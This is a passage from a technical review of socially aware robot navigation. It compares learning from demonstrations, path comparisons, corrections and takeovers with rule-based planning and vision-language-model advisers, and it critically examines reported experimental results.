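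People did not always give a robot a high rating for reaching its goal. When a person came the other way along a hallway, two controllers succeeded every time, but the dynamic window approach without social costs received an average rating of 1.75 out of 5, while a controller that plans further ahead and includes social forces received 3.85. The trial had so few runs that most differences, including this one, were not statistically significant.

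Social costs also caused new failures. At a narrow turn, the dynamic window approach with social forces failed in four of five runs because the robot stopped in the corner just as a pedestrian appeared.

Trepella and colleagues had planned to include policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error in simulation. They left these policies out because most of those trained with social costs performed badly in the real world. Another popular policy could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the classical controllers made 20 a second. These problems are a practical argument for classical methods, but they don't show how a learned planner would have performed with a faster computer.

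The evidence against classical planners comes mainly from simulations. In *TongSIM* (2025), a classical planner scored 43.1 at a crowded crossing, while people driving the robot by remote control scored 92.7. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) describes a system that combines two kinds of planning and outperformed both traditional planners and ones trained by reinforcement learning.

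These results depend on how the simulated people behave. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) reports that a policy succeeded in 81.2% of trials when trained among replayed movements of real pedestrians, but in only 58.1% when trained among pedestrians that followed the social force model. The layout of the test can also make a learned planner look better than it is. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) points out that common tests have no boundary, so a robot trained by reinforcement learning can leave the area and go around the crowd.

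RESONATE involved real people but no learned planners, which the simulations tested without real people. Raj and colleagues' earlier study tested both classical and learned planners around real people, and the planners' ranking changed with the robot and the situation.

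## What can comparisons and corrections teach that demonstrations cannot?

A demonstration shows one path that somebody found acceptable. It doesn't show which other paths would have been fine or bad, or what the driver was trying to avoid. Suppose a person steers a robot around the left side of a tree, past a flower bed and a patch of gravel. The driver may have had no objection to the right side, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) will usually treat it as worse. We also can't tell from the recording whether the driver cared about the flowers, the gravel or both.

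Collecting more demonstrations doesn't necessarily help. In most of the three hours of demonstrations used to train CREStE, the driver went straight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this made it hard for a policy that copies the driver to learn why the driver sometimes turned aside.

Researchers can instead show a person a counterfactual path, one the robot could have taken in the same scene, and ask what they think of it. The person can reject a path through the flowers without anyone driving the robot along it.

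### From choices to costs

The standard way to learn from such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first option's reward is higher by 1, and 98% if it is higher by 4.

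In the first courtyard, suppose the gardener's cost for a metre of flower bed is 3. The paved detour then costs 14 and the direct route costs 18. A third route, which clips the corner of the bed, has 9 m of pavement and 2 m of flowers, so it costs 15. Since reward is negative cost, the gardener would choose the detour over the direct route 98% of the time, but over the corner route only 73% of the time. The formula that gives these percentages is the one Ziebart and colleagues use for taxi routes, applied to a choice between two paths.

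To learn from people's choices, software looks for rewards that make those choices likely. For each comparison, it computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.02 if that probability was 98%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 3.9 if it was 2%. The rewards therefore change most when the software confidently predicted the wrong choice.

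Inconsistent answers help us estimate the size of a cost difference. If the gardener picks the detour over the corner route in 73 of 100 comparisons, the cost difference under the model is 1, so c must be 3. If the gardener picks the detour every time, we learn only that the difference is large. SPACER's preference strengths fit the same scale, and a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a person who picks the better terrain 75% of the time. But we can't tell from the model whether a gardener is nearly indifferent or careless.

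The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each choice is

exp(reward of the chosen option) / sum of exp(reward) over the options still available

and the probability of the ranking is the product of these. The gardener would put the detour first with a probability of 72%, and then the corner route ahead of the direct route with a probability of 95%. The full ranking therefore has a probability of 69%. A ranking of ten paths contains 45 pairwise comparisons, so it can provide much more information than a single choice.

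### Choosing the question

People tire of answering questions, so active preference learning software chooses the most informative comparisons. Suppose c could be anywhere between 1 and 7. The software could ask the gardener to choose between the direct route and a 22 m detour, which cost the same when c is 4. Either answer halves the range. The next question would use a detour of 16 m or 28 m, depending on the first answer, and after three questions the range would be 0.75 wide. Asking about a 60 m detour would add no information, because the direct route has a lower cost for every value of c in the range.

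This assumes that the answers are reliable. If the gardener's c is close to 4, the gardener is almost equally likely to choose the direct route or the 22 m detour, and a wrong answer would rule out the true value. Some methods therefore allow for uncertainty when two paths are similar. The maximum regret method, from the simulated driving study described earlier, favours pairs of paths for which acting on the wrong weights would be worst for the user.

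### Learning from corrections

A person can also correct a path instead of choosing between two. Wilde, Kulić and Smith, in *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices*, present a method in which the user sees a planned path on a map and redraws any part they dislike. Each correction gives an inequality:

cost of the corrected path < cost of the robot's path

A correction assumes less than a demonstration does. Suppose the robot proposes the direct route and the gardener redraws it as the corner route. If we treat the drawing as a demonstration, the corner route must be the best of the three, so c is between 1.5 and 2.5. A correction only has to be better than the robot's proposal, which means c is above 1.5. A gardener with a c of 3 may have drawn the corner route as a quick improvement, and the upper limit of 2.5 would then be wrong.

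Many sets of costs can fit the same corrections. If the robot raised the cost of only the cells it had planned to cross, it might next propose almost the same path, shifted slightly to one side. Wilde and colleagues therefore choose costs that are similar in neighbouring cells and close to a default value. They also learn costs for manoeuvres such as sharp turns, which apply everywhere on the map.

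If every correction is a real improvement, the method provably finds the best path for every training task eventually, because each correction permanently rules out the path the robot proposed and there are only finitely many paths. Real users sometimes draw a path they don't actually prefer, but the simulated users in the experiment always met this condition. They corrected paths on a map of the University of Waterloo campus with 2,752 cells. After 20 rounds, the planned paths were similar to the users' best ones, including on tasks not used for learning.

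### CREStE: adding rejected paths to IRL

CREStE learns from both demonstrations and rejected paths. Its first stage uses camera images and lidar to build an overhead map of features, with help from large vision models trained on internet images. A second, much smaller network converts the features into a reward for each cell. Zhang and colleagues train this second network in three phases:

1. They train it on demonstrations alone.
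2. They plan a path for each recorded scene and look for scenes where it departs from the driver's. For each of these, software generates ten alternatives by shifting three points on the driver's path sideways, typically by about a metre. The operator looks at the camera image and an overhead view and marks the unacceptable paths.
3. They retrain the network on the demonstrations and the rejected paths together, then repeat the second and third phases as needed.

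Marking between one and five paths per scene was enough to improve the rewards significantly. The training objective is

reward of the demonstration − [α × reward of the rejected paths + (1 − α) × reward of the robot's own path]

The network adjusts the rewards to widen this difference, while the robot's path changes to maximize its reward. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary IRL, while at 1 the network learns only from the contrast between demonstrations and rejected paths. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5. They derive the objective from the Bradley–Terry model, treating the demonstration as preferable to any blend of the robot's path and the rejected paths, and then simplify it to make training easier.

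The extra term matters once the robot's path matches the demonstration. In the courtyard, ordinary IRL stops learning when the robot takes the detour, because there is no difference left to correct. If the operator has rejected the corner route, CREStE keeps raising the cost of flowers relative to pavement. The operator can also leave a harmless alternative unmarked, so the robot isn't taught to avoid it. The method can't yet learn which of two rejected paths is worse.

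People judge whole paths, but CREStE stores the result as one value per cell. Each value depends on the cell's surroundings, so the network could in principle assign a higher penalty per metre to a narrow strip of flowers than to a wide bed. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Each system drove a Jackal robot twice at each of five urban sites, along routes of about 100 m. The table shows interventions per 100 m, averaged across sites.

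| System | Two sites in the training data | Three new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric planner | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| PACER with geometric costs | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| ViNT (policy that copies drivers) | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| CREStE without rejected paths | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| CREStE without map completion | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Full CREStE | 2.3 | 1.5 |

At the familiar sites, rejected paths reduced interventions by 70%. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues present this figure as an improvement over existing methods, but in the results it comes from comparing CREStE with a version of itself without rejected paths. They report a 69% reduction at new sites, although the averages in their table imply 79%. In a longer test in a new area, CREStE drove 1.9 km with one intervention, while PACER needed 48 and ran out of time after 1.3 km.

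This is good evidence that rejected paths improve the match with preferences, not just collision avoidance. All the systems had the same geometric module to prevent serious collisions, and operators also stepped in when a robot left the sidewalk or ignored a crosswalk. The experiment doesn't show whether rejected paths are the best use of people's time. The full system had more human input than the version without rejected paths, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test what the same effort would have achieved if put into more demonstrations.

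### HALO: rankings from five questions

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, avoid asking people to judge individual paths. Their annotators look at an image from the robot's camera, together with the driver's action at that moment, and answer five yes-or-no questions:

- Can the robot turn left?
- Can it turn right?
- Can it slow down?
- Can it speed up?
- Is it in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally?

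Software then creates a grid of possible speeds and turning rates around the driver's action. Each option gets a score that falls with its distance from that action:

exp(−difference in speed / τ₁) × exp(−difference in turning rate / τ₂)

The annotator's answers set τ₁ and τ₂, which control how quickly the score falls in each direction. If the annotator favours one direction, that direction gets at least 95% of the total score. If the annotator reports danger, the software replaces the driver's action with a corrective one, usually a slower speed and a sharp turn. The scores rank all the actions, and a neural network learns rewards from these rankings using the Plackett–Luce model. To judge an action, the network projects the resulting path onto the image and focuses on the ground the robot would cross.

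The training data came from 25 SCAND drives, with about 107,000 images, and 116 new recordings, with about 33,000. Around 100 of the new recordings stop just before the robot would have collided or done something unsafe, so they provide examples of bad navigation, which SCAND mostly lacks. Annotators could reuse their answers from one image to the next until the scene changed, so they made far fewer separate judgements than there were images.

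The ranking also contains less human judgment than it appears to, because a formula produces most of it and the driver's action always comes first unless the annotator reports danger. The question "Can the robot turn left?" is mainly about what is possible, so two annotators might reasonably give different answers when a left turn would take the robot into a flower bed.

Seneviratne and colleagues tested HALO's rewards on a Husky robot in three places, with ten runs per system in each. They trained a navigation policy with the rewards and also used them as a cost in a planner based on the dynamic window approach.

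| System | Successes at a crosswalk | On pavement in low light | In a hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window planner with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Dynamic window planner with HALO's rewards, no lidar | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VANP (learned camera-based policy) | 6 | 6 | not reported |
| Policy trained on hand-designed rewards, with lidar | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy trained on HALO's rewards, no lidar | 8 | 9 | 8 |

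The paper reports a success rate at least 33.3% higher than the best camera-based methods, with paths 12.9% shorter and 26.6% closer to a human driver's. All three figures match comparisons with VANP at the crosswalk alone. The first two come from HALO's policy and the third from its planner, so no single version of HALO achieved all three.

The comparison between the two trained policies is more informative because they share a learning algorithm and differ in their rewards. The policy trained on HALO's rewards succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, and the one trained on hand-designed rewards succeeded in 6. But the gain was in obstacle avoidance, since success meant reaching the goal without a collision and the advantage was clearest around glass walls, which lidar fails to detect.

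The evidence on preferences is mixed. At the crosswalk, the lidar planner ignored the sidewalk, and its maximum distance from the human path averaged 1.7 m, compared with 0.9 m for the planner using HALO's rewards. In low light, the lidar planner averaged 0.7 m and HALO's planner 1.6 m. Seneviratne and colleagues explain that HALO's planner kept a large distance from pedestrians there. This may be considerate, but the human driver evidently didn't think so much space was necessary.

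### CHOP: imitate the best path or learn a reward?

For *CHOP* (2026), Seneviratne, An and colleagues returned to SCAND and collected comparisons between paths. Each image has four candidates: the path the robot took, two copies rotated left and right, and one drawn towards whichever side the annotator favours. Four paths make six pairs, so about 188,000 images give 1.1 million comparisons. For each pair, annotators choose the safer or more appropriate path, considering obstacles, people nearby and progress towards the goal. They can also answer "both bad" or "no preference", and the researchers leave those answers out of training.

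The number of images overstates how varied the data is. SCAND contains 8.7 hours of driving, so there are about six images for each second, and neighbouring images will often show nearly the same scene.

Eight people annotated the scenes, with two judging each scene independently. The two agreed 79.3% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.72. This is fairly good agreement, but some judgements depended on who was asked. Seneviratne and colleagues don't describe the eight annotators further, and no pedestrians from the scenes took part. A wider range of people might not agree as often.

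They used the comparisons in two ways to retrain three existing camera-based policies. One version imitates the path that won the most comparisons for each image. The other first trains a network to predict rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, then adjusts the policy to minimise

−reward of the new path + β × distance from the original policy's path

where β sets how closely the policy must stay to its earlier behaviour. On held-out drives, the reward network agreed with the annotators' choice in 83% of comparisons.

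Imitating the winning paths discards much of what the annotators said. If those paths pass a bollard sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that imitates them may average the two and hit the bollard. Kretzschmar and colleagues had to avoid the same problem with people passing in a corridor. A reward network can learn that both sides are good and the middle is bad. It can also score paths that nobody drew, but those scores are only predictions, which is a reason to keep the policy close to its original behaviour.

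The table compares both versions with the same policies trained on SCAND's recorded paths. The percentages are averages across the three policies on held-out SCAND scenes. The other results come from 135 indoor runs with a four-legged robot, 45 for each kind of training.

| Measure | Recorded path | Preferred path | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | baseline | −49.7% | −53.1% |
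| Distance from the preferred path | baseline | −45.1% | −53.3% |
| Successes in 45 runs | 9 | 22 | 25 |
| Collisions or interventions per run | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Both versions clearly improved on the recorded paths, which can contain joystick errors and delays. A learned reward's advantage over imitation is less certain. The learned reward produced only three more successes, which could easily be chance, although it also led to fewer collisions and interventions. With one policy, ViNT, imitation increased collisions and interventions in two of the three test locations.

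Most of these measures concern obstacles. The robot had no separate system to prevent collisions, so an ordinary lidar planner may already provide much of the improvement. Distance from the preferred path comes closest to measuring preference, but annotators chose those paths partly for their clearance from obstacles. The tests included no flower beds, queues or conversations, so they can't show whether CHOP would drive around them.

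### What a still image leaves out

CHOP's annotators judged each pair of paths on a single image. An image can show a flower bed, but it may not show whether a pedestrian is walking towards the robot or standing still, or how fast a cyclist is approaching. A path that seems to leave people enough room in the image could block someone a second later. Still images therefore suit preferences about terrain better than preferences about moving people.

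A camera also has a limited field of view. In one of HALO's examples, the human driver turned sharply left, apparently into oncoming traffic. Seneviratne and colleagues suggest that the driver might have seen something outside the frame, such as a clearer route. Anyone judging the turn from the image would probably call it a mistake. Similarly, HALO's robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view.

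CREStE's rewards likewise depend on sensor readings from a single moment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the system when it has to negotiate with pedestrians or back out of a dead end.

### FlowPilot: takeovers as comparisons

A supervisor who takes over from a moving robot can see how the scene is developing. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) use these takeovers to train FlowPilot, a sidewalk navigation policy that relies on one camera and GPS. They record both the path the robot had planned and the path the supervisor drove instead, so each takeover provides a comparison.

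FlowPilot first learns by imitating people, using training data that include 300 hours of driving by 281 remotely operated sidewalk robots. To plan, it assigns a probability to each of 64 typical manoeuvres, such as a gentle left turn, and refines the chosen one into a precise path for the next few seconds.

After a takeover, software matches the supervisor's path and the robot's path to their nearest typical manoeuvres. Training then reduces

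−ln σ(β × [ln p(supervisor's manoeuvre) − ln p(robot's manoeuvre)])

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, p is the probability FlowPilot gives to a manoeuvre, and β sets how strongly differences count. The policy's own log-probabilities take the place of rewards, so there is no need for a separate reward network. Suppose β is 1, and FlowPilot gives a probability of 20% to the supervisor's manoeuvre and 60% to its own. The loss is 1.39. If training changes these to 50% and 30%, the loss falls to 0.47.

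If the supervisor made only a small adjustment, both paths may match the same manoeuvre, and this part of the loss then provides no training signal. A second part trains FlowPilot to reproduce the supervisor's exact path. It also pulls the rejected manoeuvre back towards its typical form, because pushing the policy directly away from the rejected path could also damage good paths nearby. Further terms keep the policy close to its original behaviour, so that a few corrections don't erase what it learned from 300 hours of driving.

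He and colleagues tested FlowPilot on 16 real sidewalk routes totalling about 2.8 km. Learning from takeovers reduced the share of the distance under human control from 2.0% to 1.2%. It also reduced the number of interventions per unit of distance by 52.1%, from 0.073 to 0.035. They don't state the unit, but they take the measure from CREStE, which uses 100 m. If they also use 100 m and drove each route once, total interventions fell from about two to about one. They also report fewer interventions in a further 17.8 km of driving at dusk and at night.

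Researchers supervised these runs and took over when the robot came too close to people or obstacles or drifted towards ground where it shouldn't drive. The intervention count therefore reflects both safety and preference. It may also reflect adaptation to the robot, since the tuning was partly meant to adjust for differences in cameras and mechanics. Correcting a steering error can reduce interventions without teaching the policy anything about what people want.

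The simulations separate some of these effects, although their corrections came from a planning program instead of a person. Each system made 300 attempts to navigate 20 m stretches of sidewalk with obstacles. The table shows the results for the basic robot.

| System | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPilot before corrections | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger (imitates the corrections) | 31% | 24% | 30% |
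| FlowPilot with corrections, free to depart from its original behaviour | 29% | 50% | 18% |
| FlowPilot with corrections, kept close to its original behaviour | 55% | 31% | 14% |

Treating corrections as comparisons worked better than imitating them only when the policy also stayed close to its original behaviour. Preserving the earlier training therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the comparisons.

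The full method reached the goal more often and collided less, but it left the sidewalk in 14% of attempts, up from 1%. The rate also rose on two other simulated robots. He and colleagues don't explain the increase. Interventions didn't increase in the real-world tests, where a supervisor would normally have stepped in if the robot left the sidewalk. Still, the simulation results show that a policy can get better at avoiding obstacles while getting worse at staying where people want it.

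## Can people simply tell the robot what they want, in rules or in words?

The methods so far infer costs from what people do or choose. A gardener could also say "keep off the flowers", but the planner needs that request in a form it can use. Engineers can write it as a formal rule, or a language model can interpret it while the robot drives.

### Penalties and limits

A planner can apply a written rule as a weighted cost, which penalizes any path that breaks the rule. It can also apply the rule as a hard constraint, such as a keep-out zone, which excludes those paths.

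As in the courtyard, enough extra distance will outweigh any penalty. If the cost function adds 1 for each metre of travel and 50 for cutting between two people in conversation, the robot cuts through whenever that saves more than 50 m, even though the length of the detour makes no difference to the two people. A hard constraint stops the robot from cutting through, however long the detour, but it can leave the robot with no path.

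Weighted sums also rule out some compromises. Suppose one route is 10 m long and crushes ten flowers, a second is 14 m long and crushes seven, and a third is 20 m long and crushes none. The second route scores better than the first only if each crushed flower counts as more than 1.3 m of travel, and better than the third only if it counts as less than 0.9 m. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner never picks the second route, even if the owner would. The sudden jumps that Lu found in paths around people have the same cause. With a hard limit of seven flowers, the planner would pick the second route because it is the shortest one allowed.

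Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) add in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that good weights depend heavily on the scenario and that people easily misinterpret them.

### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking rules by priority instead of weighting them. They developed the idea at nuTonomy for self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook gives every outcome a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess speed. A yes-or-no score would not favor a brief violation over a long one when a car has to break the limit.

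If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way. If "do not cut between people" ranks above "keep the path short", the robot takes a detour around the people, whether the detour is 80 m or 800 m long.

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car comes up behind an obstacle. It can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or leave more room by crossing the lane boundary. "Do not get blocked" is the top rule, so stopping is the worst option. The car squeezes past if staying in the lane ranks above leaving room, and crosses the boundary if leaving room ranks higher. Designers can also leave those two rules unranked and let someone else decide later. Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations, based on public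 discussion, should ideally set the priorities, and that regional rulebooks should cover local customs.

A rulebook always identifies a least bad path, even when every path breaks the top rule, but it may be a path nobody would accept. If the top rule counts the seconds a robot spends close to people, the robot will travel an extra kilometre to cut that time from 2.0 seconds to 1.9. Standing still may satisfy every rule about people, so a robot whose rulebook ranks progress too low will freeze.

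Halder and colleagues' method reduces the first problem. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels, then combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule first. In a decimal version, scores of 0 for people, 3 for flowers and 7 for distance would become 037, which is preferred to 100 because it is lower. An ordinary solver can minimise this number, and the rounding turns tiny differences into ties that lower-ranked rules can break.

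*Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) uses fallback levels to handle conflicts. The robot tries to keep a distance suited to what people are doing, respect their general personal space, avoid collisions and arrive on time. If it can't do everything, it drops the social constraints but still tries to avoid collisions and arrive on time.

### One rule, scored on a path

Some rules concern timing, which a cost map doesn't represent. Signal temporal logic lets engineers write such rules precisely, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Suppose a robot must stay at least 1.2 m from people and come within 1 m of a gate in 30 seconds. The rule is

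always, from 0 to 30 s: (distance to nearest person − 1.2) ≥ 0

and

eventually, from 0 to 30 s: (1 − distance to gate) ≥ 0

The table gives a path to check against it, with only four moments for simplicity.

| Time (s) | Distance to nearest person (m) | Distance to gate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The score, called robustness, measures how well the path satisfies the rule. "Always" takes the lowest value of its bracket over time, which is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. "Eventually" takes the highest, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "And" takes the lower of the two, so the path scores −0.3. As *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) explains, a path satisfies a rule if its robustness is zero or above. This path fails because the robot came 30 cm too close to the person. If the robot passed at 1.4 m instead,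 the path would score 0.2.

A robot that followed someone at 0.9 m for the whole trip would also score −0.3, because the standard score depends only on the worst moment. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing. Engineers can also use these formulas to test a finished robot.

Few users will write rules in temporal logic, though. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret it, and note that in practice experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. To follow a rule about queues, the robot also needs software that can detect them.

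### Scoring candidate motions

A vision-language model (VLM), trained on images and text, can recognise a queue in a camera image and take instructions in ordinary language. It can score motions that a planner proposes, set the weights of a planner or trained policy, or produce the path itself. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), a survey, divides the field more finely than these three uses. It concludes that hybrids of VLMs and conventional planners are among the most practical designs.

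An early example of scoring is the system that Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, built around OpenAI's GPT-4V. When a detector finds a person, gesture or door, the software sends the VLM a camera image and a few instructions, such as to pass people on the right. The VLM answers with a direction and a change of speed. The planner then adds a social cost to its usual goal and obstacle costs:

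social cost = w₁ × |speed − recommended speed| + w₂ × |turning rate − recommended turning rate|

Song and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot indoors with one person at a time, in four situations with 21 runs each. The VLM system had 6 collisions or emergency takeovers in 84 runs, compared with 22 for the same planner without the social cost and 37 for behaviour cloning trained on SCAND. Participants also rated the VLM system highest in every situation. Its average success rate was 27 points higher than the plain planner's, but 25 of those points come from a test in which the person gestured for the robot to stop. The plain planner could not recognise gestures, so it failed all 21 runs.

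"Left" and "slow down" are crude instructions in a busy scene. The system in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* instead draws three to six collision-free paths on the camera image, and a VLM picks one. To get faster answers, the researchers had GPT-4o choose paths in 4,851 SCAND images, then trained the smaller Qwen-2.5 7B to make similar choices.

They tested it on a Spot robot, with three runs in each of four staged scenes: a person on a ladder, a walking conversation, people taking photographs, and a queue. It never entered the areas the researchers had marked as socially off limits. Their version of VLM-Social-Nav failed to finish within 90 seconds in two of the scenes. A third system, which detects social groups, spent an average of 8.3 seconds in the danger zone around the ladder, where there was no group to detect. The VLM could handle the ladder without a specific rule for it, but its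 standards for polite behavior came from GPT-4o, not from preferences stated by people at the test site.

### Setting the weights

In *G2-Nav*, a vision-language model (VLM) sets the peak cost around each person or object with a score from 1 to 5, or −1 for a person the robot could usefully follow because they are walking the same way. The VLM also identifies the ground where the robot may drive. An ordinary planner then finds the path.

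The researchers tested six systems in a crowded 150 m campus corridor, with six runs each. A supervisor paused the robot if it was about to hit something or enter an off-limits car park.

| System | Pauses for safety | Pauses at the car park | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2-Nav | 0 | 0 | 278 |
| Dynamic window approach | 2 | 0 | 392 |
| Social force model | 3 | 13 | 352 |
| Planner that follows people | 6 | 7 | 322 |
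| From Obstacles to Etiquette | 10 | 11 | 518 |
| CityWalker (policy trained on web videos) | 15 | 9 | 403 |

The path-selection system, which had done well in its own tests, needed 21 pauses here. It may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers replaced its specially trained model with GPT-5.4 Nano, which they also used for G2-Nav. The social force model spent the least time within 30 cm of obstacles, 4.4 seconds compared with 6.9 for G2-Nav.

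Unlike G2-Nav, the system in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) takes requests from the people around it. A vision-language model describes the room, lighting, objects and people. A language model uses this description and the user's feedback to write a rule, such as keeping farther from people in the kitchen, which the user can read and edit. A second language model turns the stored rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. The robot's policy has already learned to adjust its behavior to these weights, so it needs no retraining when they change.

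In 27 test scenes, the weights from the best language model, Mistral Large 2.1, differed by an average of 0.10 from the intended weights, which the researchers had chosen themselves. The average difference for GPT-4o was 0.14. The researchers also asked 24 people to rate the written rules, which scored above 6 out of 7 for both models, but the participants never saw a robot follow the rules.

The researchers then ran a Toyota service robot in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, five times per condition. When they asked it to keep away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 m to 1.25 m in the office, from 1.42 m to 2.01 m in the kitchen and from 0.94 m to 1.23 m in the supermarket.

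With a preference for efficiency, the robot's average path in the kitchen shortened from 3.26 m to 2.96 m, but its speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s, so the trip took roughly 33 seconds instead of 14. The system had translated "efficiency" into a weight that favours short paths, but a person who asks a robot to be efficient probably wants it to arrive sooner. With only four weights, the system also has no direct way to represent a request to keep off the flowers.

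### Producing the path directly

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a goal, sometimes given in words, directly into a motion. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such model, OmniVLA, treats people differently from objects. They digitally replaced pedestrians in SCAND images with bins, traffic cones and similar objects in the same positions. On average, OmniVLA left people only 2 mm more room than objects. How far it swerved depended mainly on how strongly the obstacle stood out from the background.

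Yet the model's internal signals distinguished people from objects, and simple classifiers could use them to predict approaching danger with about 74% accuracy. Wang and colleagues concluded that OmniVLA had the relevant information but had not learned to act on it.

They retrained it in two stages. The first used about 26,700 pairs of images and penalised the model unless it left a person at least 15 cm more room than the matching object. The second used later moments in each recording to teach the model to slow down or stop about a second before the robot came too close to something. The table shows the results on 4,902 unseen SCAND frames. Counterfactual accuracy is how often the model treats the person and the matching object differently in the intended way.

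| Version | Near-collisions | Counterfactual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original OmniVLA | 2,460 | 52.8% |
| First stage only | 2,580 | 96.0% |
| Second stage only | 1,043 | 36.0% |
| Both stages | 334 | 93.0% |

The model learned to favour people only in the first stage and became safer only in the second. After both, it gave people just 4.5 cm more room than objects on average, so the high accuracy reflects a consistent but small difference. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the robot. In a small trial with a real four-legged robot and a pedestrian, the retrained model reached the goal in all five runs and the original in one.

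The model learned to leave people more room from a penalty the researchers used in training. The study shows that this kind of model can learn a social rule, but doesn't test whether a bystander could teach it one by speaking.

### Slow answers

Cai and colleagues put a VLM's usual delay at a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds, but a robot among people may need to replan about ten times a second. G2-Nav's queries took 4 seconds on average in the corridor, enough for the robot to travel 4 m at its top speed. In Sethuraman and colleagues' system, the three steps took about 19 seconds in total. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for language-guided navigation pause the simulation while the model computes, which hides the effect of delay.

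The usual remedy is to let a fast planner or policy keep driving and apply the VLM's advice when it arrives. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, also reduce the influence of advice as it ages. Their planner picks the path with the highest value of

planner's score + λ × exp(−age of advice / τ) × similarity to the advised path

where λ sets the VLM's influence and τ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. If τ is 4 seconds, advice keeps 61% of its weight after 2 seconds and 14% after 8. In simulations with a deliberately weakened planner, this method kept the success rate above 80% with delays of up to 5 seconds. When the robot simply followed the VLM's last choice, success collapsed once the delay exceeded 2 seconds.

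### Weak spatial judgement

VLMs can recognise a cyclist more easily than they can judge how far away the cyclist is. Cai and colleagues cite SocialNav-SUB, a benchmark on which VLMs struggled with spatial questions about social scenes. Wang and colleagues add that the models did worse than simple rules. Zhang and colleagues, who built CREStE, also found that general-purpose models transferred poorly to urban navigation.

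Designers can reduce the problem by letting conventional software measure distances and asking the VLM only to choose a path. Peng and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 difficult sidewalk scenes, with a learned planner supplying the paths. They measured the average distance between the path the VLM chose and the one a human operator drove.

| Who chooses the path | Average error (m) | Median delay (s) |
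|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.64 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.16 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.21 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.20 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.47 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.77 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.27 | 2.7 |

The best path available in each scene had an average error of 0.39 m, so even Gemini 3 Flash closed only 38% of the gap. Its median delay was also longer than the 5 seconds simulated. On routine streets it did worse than the planner alone, which is why Peng and colleagues combine the two. Stronger models have appeared since, so VLMs may now score higher.

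### Sensitivity to wording

*Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026) measured how much the wording of instructions matters. GPT-4o looked at images from two datasets, SNEI and MUSON, and chose one of six commands, such as "stop" or "turn left". The table shows how often its choice matched the labelled answer.

| Instructions before the question | SNEI (60 images) | MUSON (160 images) |
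|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| Description of the task | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Description, plus "compete against other AI systems" | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| Description, plus "explain your reasoning and compete against humans" | 63.3% | 56.3% |

A sensible description of the task made the answers slightly worse, but the gap between the best prompt and no prompt on SNEI is only five images, which could be chance. Prompt wording had a larger effect on some small models that Xiao and Yamasaki had trained for the task. One scored 26.9% on MUSON with a prompt to compete against other AI systems and 56.3% with a prompt to compete against its past self, though neither instruction concerns navigation.

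Developers can test several prompts on the model they plan to use and settle on one, but they can't control how a passer-by words a request. Sethuraman and colleagues' readable rules help with such requests by letting users check how the system has interpreted their words before the robot acts on them.

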